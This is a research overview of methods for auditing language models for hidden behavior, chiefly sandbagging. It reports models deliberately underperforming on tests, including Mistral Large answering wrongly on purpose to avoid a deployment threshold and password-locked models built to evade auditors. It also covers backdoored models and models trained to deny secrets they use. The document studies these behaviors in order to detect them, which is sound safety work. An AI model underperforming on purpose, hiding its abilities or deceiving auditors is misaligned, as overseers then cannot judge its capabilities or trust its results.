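Written descriptions of neurons could help predict when a neuron should be active. Tigges and colleagues gave such descriptions to a judge model, which distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But suppose the judge is wrong about 5% of each kind of passage and the neuron is active in 1% of ordinary passages. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 and wrongly pick 495. The neuron would be inactive in 84% of the passages the judge picked, so finding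 it inactive in one of them would provide only about 0.25 bits of information.

### Matched prompts

Running the same model on two prompts that differ in one respect gives a better expectation, as in the comparison that revealed the suppressed "can't answer" features. In an audit, the prompts might differ in whether a task looks like a test, or in whether the model has a reason to do badly. Lindsey notes that Anthropic's investigations of misconduct often depend on which parts of the context drove a model's decision. Matched prompts can help identify those parts.

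*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) used two versions of a task to study sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. The instructions encouraged Mistral Large, an open model, to do its best on school mathematics problems. While opening files, the model came across a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well. In the control version, the note warned that it would not be deployed if it did badly. Both versions mention deployment, so the mention alone can't explain a difference in performance.

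With the first note, Mistral Large solved 66.6% of 30 problems. It often wrote that it was answering incorrectly to stay below the threshold, so someone reading its reasoning could have detected the deliberate errors without any other test.

Pairing questions also gives a more sensitive test than comparing two averages. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that a model gets right in one version and wrong in the other. Suppose that accuracy on 100 questions differs by 10 points. If 15 questions favor one version and 5 favor the other, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. With 25 against 15, the difference is still 10 points, but chance would produce it about 15% of the time.

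The weakness of this method is that the auditor has to guess what to vary. If a model underperforms unless the prompt contains a secret password, comparing two prompts without it will reveal nothing.

### Reading the answer at middle layers

If late layers suppress the right answer, an auditor may find it by reading the model's prediction at an earlier layer. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tried this in *Overthinking the Truth* on models that were imitating mistakes. They gave each model up to 40 examples of a classification task, with labels that were either all correct or all wrong, then asked it to classify a new text. They used the logit lens to read a prediction at every layer.

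Accuracy was similar for both kinds of examples in the early layers, then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Halawi and colleagues also zeroed parts of the network after layer 16. The table gives average accuracy on 14 datasets:

| Removed from GPT-J after layer 16 | Wrong labels in examples | Correct labels in examples |
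|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| All layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| MLP layers only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Removing the late layers raised accuracy by about 10 points when the examples were wrong and lowered it only slightly when they were right. Almost all of the gain came from removing attention heads. Some of these heads copied the false labels from earlier examples, and removing five of them reduced the gap between the two kinds of prompt by 38.9% on average. The late layers therefore harmed the right answer mainly by promoting a wrong one. A middle-layer reading can show that an answer became less likely in later layers, but not whether a component directly lowered its score.

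Removing the late layers also recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Accuracy was still 16 points lower with wrong labels than with correct ones, compared with 28 points lower in the full model. In the larger GPT-NeoX, removing late layers raised accuracy with wrong labels by less than one point, which is within the margin of error.

Later work applied the same approach to other problems. Halawi and colleagues report that a follow-up used their findings to detect prompt injection. The approach is also well suited to the unlearned models whose last layers make a known answer less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders can reveal traits of a user, such as occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation.

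False alarms are a problem because middle layers often contain a legitimate intermediate step, such as "spider" on the way to "8", instead of the final answer. An auditor would have to know how often the middle-layer reading differs from the final answer on similar questions when nothing is wrong.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers can usually also compare a model with the version from before its latest training. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues that fixed tests cover only the risks their designers thought of, and that comparing a new model with an older one can reveal behavior nobody expected.

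Comparing sparse features this way requires knowing which features in the two models correspond. If researchers train a separate autoencoder for each model, feature 500 in one may be unrelated to feature 500 in the other. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues addressed this by taking an autoencoder trained on the original model and training it further along with the model, so they could follow how each feature changed. Comparing neurons doesn't have this problem, because further training changes a neuron's weights but not its place in the network.

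Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a finetuned model, one that had received additional training, with the same neuron in the base model. They used models that researchers had deliberately given one of three problems:

- backdoors
- emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful material makes a model misbehave more broadly
- subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output

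Researchers looked for the neurons behind each trained behavior and built auditing methods that search the model's weights for them. These neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

Finetuning tended to reuse neurons' existing functions. An auditor should therefore look for familiar neurons that have become stronger or weaker, not only for new ones. Suppose a neuron's average activation on a set of prompts is 3 in the base model and 0.2 in the finetuned one. In a recording of the finetuned model alone, it would be one weak neuron among hundreds of thousands. Comparison with the base model shows that it would normally be active on these prompts.

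The change still needs an interpretation. In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This makes it easier to work out what a changed neuron is doing on a particular prompt, though it can do something else on another prompt.

Testing so many neurons makes false alarms likely. In a model with 460,000 neurons, a threshold that 0.1% of harmless changes exceed would falsely flag about 460 neurons. Models trained specifically for testing may also make the method look better than it is. Cywiński and colleagues found that their first versions of two such models had activations biased toward the secret, which made reading activations unrealistically effective for one of them. They later added ten times as much unrelated chat data to the training mix to prevent this.

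The comparison can also miss behavior that the base model already has, such as Mythos Preview's tendency toward concealment.

### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights, a test that doesn't require guessing where the suppression is. Noise should make an ordinary model perform worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt whatever is suppressing its performance before it damages the underlying ability.

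They raised the noise from zero in 100 small steps, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and tested the model at each step. They then calculated

improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise ÷ accuracy without noise

and used the highest ratio from the five trials. The table gives four of their results:

| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | Ratio in control | Ratio when underperforming |
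|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 medium, school science | Instruction in the prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction in the prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school mathematics | Missing password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

A classifier that used only these ratios distinguished sandbagging from ordinary performance with an average accuracy of 96.2% on models it had not been trained on.

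The ratio depends heavily on the starting point. An increase from 5% to 50% gives a ratio of 10, while an increase from 60% to 100% gives only 1.67. Taking the best of hundreds of results also favors those that are high by chance, which is why some ordinary models score slightly above 1.

Two of the noisy versions of Mistral Large solved all 30 problems, which luck doesn't explain. A model with an independent two-thirds chance of solving each problem would solve all 30 about once in 190,000 attempts. Those two versions also stopped mentioning the note in their reasoning. In either case the noise revealed the hidden ability, but it may have done so by making the model disregard the note rather than by disabling a component that blocked its answers.

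Tice and colleagues consider the increases large enough to detect sandbagging without an honest model for comparison. Taylor and colleagues later got much weaker results with a version of the method. The ratio averaged 1.094 (spread 0.116) on tasks where their models underperformed and 1.038 (spread 0.076) where the models performed well. If these spreads are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normal, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would detect only about 28% of the cases of underperformance.

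Both studies included password-locked models, so the locks alone can't explain the disagreement. Taylor and colleagues used harder tasks, including coding and simulated hacking. Tice and colleagues had warned that noise might damage more fragile abilities before it disrupts the sandbagging.

### An audit with five unknown models

In a study by Taylor and colleagues, one team of researchers created five models and another team tried to find which were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless a prompt contained the right password. The other three did not sandbag, though two had odd behaviors meant to mislead detectors. The auditors did not know the passwords. The rules also barred them from working out which original models the five came from, so they could not compare the finetuned models with their base models.

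In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary prompts and use linear probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and judged only Cedar fit to deploy. Cedar had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked ordinary.

One of the false alarms came from a wrong expectation. Yew was a copy of the small, trusted model the auditors used for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. Because it looked larger, they expected it to be more capable, and they put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95%. The rules of the game probably encouraged exaggerated probabilities, but the auditors still mistook Yew's lack of ability for deliberate underperformance.

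The probes did better than the auditors realized. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tasks, and the final game produced no better evidence than that. After the game, the researchers made a nearly perfect matched comparison by running Cedar with and without its password. The scores were higher without the password, even when the researchers compared only questions with the same outcome, right or wrong. In tic-tac-toe, however, the scores were higher when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered.

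When the auditors told Oak to underperform, its score on the deception probe did not rise, so they disregarded the probe's scores. This kind of check can keep an auditor from treating a failed probe's low score as evidence of honesty.

The choice of baseline caused further errors. Maple, an honest model, scored high for deception compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared with a larger and more varied set. Verbal habits such as double negatives also raised probe scores in Baobab, another honest model, and the auditors could not distinguish this effect from real deception.

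Sparse features were just as sensitive to the baseline. A feature labeled as acknowledging possibly incorrect information was more active in Cedar on test questions than on ordinary chat, and this difference was larger than in the original model. But on ordinary chat the feature was 1.01 units lower in Cedar than expected, and its activation on the tests stood out only after the researchers adjusted for this. Sparse features also produced a false alarm in the original, honest model. Its most active feature on the tests was about refusing unethical requests, although the model refused none of the test questions.

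In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example of a task restored Cedar's performance, which convinced them that it was sandbagging. They also became less suspicious of Maple but wrongly changed their minds about Oak, and ended up right about two of the five models. They had run out of time to train Oak on the one task where it underperformed. When the researchers later trained it on that task, its accuracy rose by about 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13.

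The same training also improved honest models, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions. An improvement therefore shows that a model could do better, but not that it had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it.

Researchers trained the two sandbagging models directly to underperform, so neither needed to reason about deceiving anyone. A model that worked out its own strategy might leave clearer signs or resist the tests. The sample was also too small to estimate detection rates, with ten models, five of them from a simpler practice game, and one team of auditors.

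### Secrets that a refusal doesn't need

Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and the third gave advice that assumed the user was a particular gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret from one exchange, with or without information from the trained model's middle layers.

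Both the logit lens and sparse features generally improved the guesses on ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint. The same information from the base model did not help, except for the encoded instruction, which the base model could partly decode. This is good evidence that the useful signal came from the secret, not the wording of the request.

The internal methods were less useful when the auditor asked for the secret directly, and they hardly helped with the secret word. A model can refuse such a question without representing the secret at all, so on many runs the activations did not contain it. Reading activations is therefore more promising when the model is given a task that requires the hidden information.

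Methods that used only text often worked better. When the auditor wrote the opening words of a reply and had the model complete it, guesses about the encoded instruction and the user's gender were right more than 90% of the time. Adding noise to the activations helped only slightly, mostly by making the text less coherent, which occasionally revealed clues.

### Cost and use during deployment

The tests differ most in how much they require beyond an ordinary run:

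| Test | Additional requirement | Common cause of false alarms | Use during deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | A second run and a suitable change to the prompt | The change affects something else as well | On a sample of conversations |
| Middle-layer reading | Access to activations and a chosen layer | Intermediate steps that differ from the answer | Yes, at low cost |
| Base-versus-finetuned neurons | The earlier model | Harmless effects of training | Mainly in an audit |
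| Noise injection | Hundreds of noisy versions and questions with known answers | Lucky results and ordinary underperformance | No |
| Training on one example | A correct example and permission to change the weights | Real improvement in honest models | No |

A test of 100 questions requires 50,000 answers if it uses 100 noise levels and five sets of random numbers. This may be practical for short questions but not for tasks that take an agent hours. Training on one example takes less computation, but someone has to supply a correct example for each task, and Oak showed that training on one task may reveal nothing about another.

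An audit can reduce the work of later monitoring. Once a comparison with the base model has identified a few relevant neurons, a developer can check their activations on every run. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen by what activates them and what they contribute generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples.

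False alarms limit these tests more than computing requirements do. If a feature is inactive in 2% of ordinary cases, a test that flags its absence would produce about four false alarms in an audit of 200 prompts, which a researcher can examine by hand. The same test would produce about 20,000 in a million conversations.
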